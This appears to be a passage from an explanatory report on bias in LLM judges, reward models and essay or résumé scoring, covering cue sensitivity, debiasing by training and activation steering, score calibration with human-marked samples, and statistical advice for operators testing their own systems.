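The 18 judges included seven reward models. Overall sensitivity ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically as a judge. The reward models' sensitivity to statements of race ranged from 18% to 55%. A judge might lower the score of a math answer that begins with the writer's race simply because that sentence is irrelevant, so these figures don't necessarily show that the reward models penalized a particular race. Testing a version with an equally irrelevant but neutral sentence, such as "I am tall", would help separate the two explanations.

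Sensitivity also includes some noise, because it leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right. With the cues, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 7B, 886 verdicts went from right to wrong and 416 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about 10 points.

To reduce the bias, the researchers trained judges on new pairs of answers in which the worse one often had a misleading cue. They trained Qwen2.5 7B first on examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for choosing the better answer. They compared this with the same training without the misleading cues.

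| Qwen2.5 7B as a judge | Sensitivity | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Training without misleading cues | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Training with misleading cues | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

This is one of the largest reductions in any of these studies, though more than a third of it came from training alone, without the misleading cues. The version trained with the cues lost little general ability, scoring 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on four standard tests of judges than the version trained without them.

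The last column suggests that the judge may have overcorrected. A judge that ignored the cues should be about as accurate with them as without them, but this one was 5 points more accurate with them. In both the training data and most of the test, the cue pointed toward the worse answer, so the judge could do well by marking down any answer with citations or a confident tone, even though good answers can have those features too. Before using such a judge, an operator should also test it on pairs where the better answer has the cue.

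The results for race and gender, which matter more to an operator that scores people's work, could also differ from the average over 12 cues. The method requires an open-weight model, and the researchers trained theirs on eight high-end processors, so a small operator that uses a commercial judge through an API couldn't repeat it.

### Finding the bias inside a judge

An operator with access to a judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can try to correct them directly or use them as a warning. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues studied how these activations differ when an irrelevant cue changes the judge's score. They presented the same answers with and without cues, such as a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful or that 87% had found it unhelpful. They then compared the activations and looked for a direction that tracked the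 change.

They then altered the activations h at one layer of the model while it was scoring an answer:

h′ = h + α · v

Here v is the direction and α is the size of the shift. A positive α made the judge score ordinary answers as if they had the cue, and a negative α restored roughly the original scores for answers that did have it. Random directions of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect, which is good evidence that v affects the score and isn't just correlated with it.

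Huang and colleagues used a similar method in *CogBias* but found much weaker evidence that the direction mattered. Subtracting bias directions reduced biased responses by 26 to 32%, but random directions worked almost as well. A direction for one type of bias also worked about as well on the others, so part of the improvement may have come from disturbing the model in general. The correction for judgment problems lowered Qwen2.5 72B's average score on other benchmarks by 19 points, but Llama 3.3 70B's by less than 1 point.

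The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of choosing the strength of the shift, so their results can differ without either being wrong. The difference still shows that operators should include random directions in their own tests. Otherwise, they could credit a correction with an improvement that almost any disturbance would have produced.

Xu and colleagues also used the activations to predict when a cue would lower a score. On three sets of questions not used in training, their predictor had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it would assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen affected score than to a randomly chosen unaffected one 82% of the time. A predictor that used only the text reached about 0.63, and guessing would give 0.5. An operator could send the riskiest cases to a human grader, which is safer than letting the software change scores.

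The predictor was trained on seven known kinds of cue, so it may miss others. One of the seven was the writer's social identity, given by labels as extreme as "extremist". A judge's reaction to that label is weak evidence of how it treats a dialect or an ordinary name.

### Correcting scores with human-marked essays

If a judge is consistently too harsh, an operator can adjust its scores without changing the model. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared five open-weight models with human graders on almost 40,000 student essays. On one collection of essays by English learners, graded on a five-point scale, Llama 3.1 70B scored on average 0.66 points below the human graders, and gpt-oss-120b scored 1.57 points below them.

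Changing the instructions had inconsistent effects here too. A detailed grading guide reduced Llama 3.1 70B's error from −0.39 to −0.05 points when the model gave each essay a single overall grade. When the model graded grammar, vocabulary and four other features separately, the same kind of guide increased the error from −0.66 to −0.83.

The researchers suggest having people mark a small sample of essays, calculating the average error and adding it back to the model's scores. They looked for the smallest sample that would reliably show an error different from zero. A very small sample was often enough for features like grammar, where the models were much too harsh, but features like content and organization typically required many more essays.

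Correcting an error takes more data than detecting it. In an invented example, a model grades essays, and its errors have a standard deviation σ of 0.8 points. To detect an average error b at the 95% level, an operator needs roughly n = (1.96σ / b)² essays. If the model is 0.8 points too harsh on average, that is four essays, although in practice four would be too few to estimate σ. Estimating the average error to within 0.1 points takes (1.96 × 0.8 / 0.1)², or about 246 essays, however large the error is.

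Adding the same amount to every score also leaves the order of the essays and the gaps between groups unchanged. Suppose a model is 0.8 points too harsh on Japanese speakers and 0.5 points too harsh on German speakers. Adding the average, 0.65, to every score leaves the model 0.15 too harsh on Japanese speakers and makes it 0.15 too generous to German speakers. Separate corrections would require a human-marked sample for each group, and the operator would have to adjust students' grades according to their first language. That may be unlawful or unacceptable even if it makes the averages more accurate. The human grades could also be biased, and the correction would then copy that bias.

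### The argument that operators can't set the size

These results support an argument that an operator can influence a bias but can't decide how large it will be. The argument has five parts:

- **Training.** The operator usually didn't train the model, and even the developer's later training may leave stereotypes largely in place. In the Apple study, occupational biases before and after instruction training had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for Falcon and Mistral.
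- **Indirect cues.** People reveal who they are through names, colleges, dialect and phrasing. An operator can't list all of these, and instructions worked less well in the Dutch and English study when only a name revealed the person's background.
- **Context.** A correction can work with one prompt and fail with another. In résumé screening, Karvonen and Marks found large gaps once the prompt described a real employer, despite anti-bias instructions.
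- **Updates.** A developer may replace the model, and a correction made for the old one may not fit. In *CogBias*, a detector of biased activations that was trained on one model did no better than chance on another.
- **Measurement.** An operator often uses a language model to measure the bias. If that judge has the same bias, the gap will look smaller than it is, and the operator may stop too early.

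Some corrections have worked well enough to weaken parts of this argument. Karvonen and Marks reduced the average gaps in résumé screening to under 2.5 points by changing the model's activations, without retraining it. Another study removed irrelevant statements of identity from requests, which reduced the differences between users by 77%. An operator can therefore reduce a bias without controlling the model's training if it can change what the model reads or its activations.

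An operator can reduce the effect of some direct cues to exactly zero. It can delete the applicant's name before the model reads the résumé, or score each résumé under the same set of names and use the average. If a résumé gets 7.0 with one name and 6.6 with another, an applicant with either name receives 6.8. Averaging costs more because the model has to read every résumé several times, and it doesn't remove clues in the rest of the text, such as the name of a college.

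An operator can also avoid surprise updates by running a fixed version of an open-weight model, though it then misses any improvements in newer versions. The problems with training and updates therefore depend partly on the operator's choice of model, but indirect cues and context are harder to deal with. The successful corrections mostly involved a cue the researchers had identified, a fixed model and a task with a clear measure of success. These three conditions rarely all hold for a general-purpose chatbot.

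Bias is also hard to measure, but human checks can help. When people compared how chatbots answered speakers with different accents, they found differences that an LLM judge had missed. Where the output is a decision, such as whether to interview someone or refuse a request, an operator can count the outcomes without a judge.

### Testing on the operator's own traffic

A correction that worked in a published experiment may not work in an operator's own service, so the operator has to measure its effect there. It can run counterfactual tests on a random sample of real requests, with users' permission and after removing private details. The original and altered versions of each request should go through the complete system, including the system prompt, the document search and any filters. Someone who speaks the language should check any translations, so that the test doesn't measure translation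 errors.

The sample size determines what such a test can rule out. If the decision doesn't change in any of 300 pairs, the true rate of change is probably below 1% (as a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of pairs). That is reassuring for a chatbot's minor decisions but less so for a company that screens a million applicants, where 1% would be 10,000 people.

Detecting a change in bias after an update takes more data than measuring the bias once. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 résumés under two names and can measure the gap to within about 2 points. If it tests a new model on a fresh sample of the same size, the uncertainty in the difference between the two gaps is √2 times as large, or nearly 3 points. A bias that grows from 2 points to 4 could go unnoticed. Using the same résumés for both models usually reduces this uncertainty.

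Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An operator that makes ten comparisons every month at the usual 5% threshold will get about six significant results a year even if there is no bias. It can check a significant result by repeating the test on new requests before changing anything.

The opposite mistake is to try many instructions and keep the one with the smallest gap. With enough attempts, one will look good by chance. The operator should choose the instruction on one set of requests and report the result on another. The second set should also include cases where the right answer depends on the user, because the Gemini images went wrong on such requests.

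Regular tests can't detect bias triggered by a cue that nobody thought to change. An operator can look for such bias by reading complaints and comparing actual outcomes between groups, if it has lawful access to that information. It can also decide in advance how large a gap would make it switch models or hand the decision to a person.
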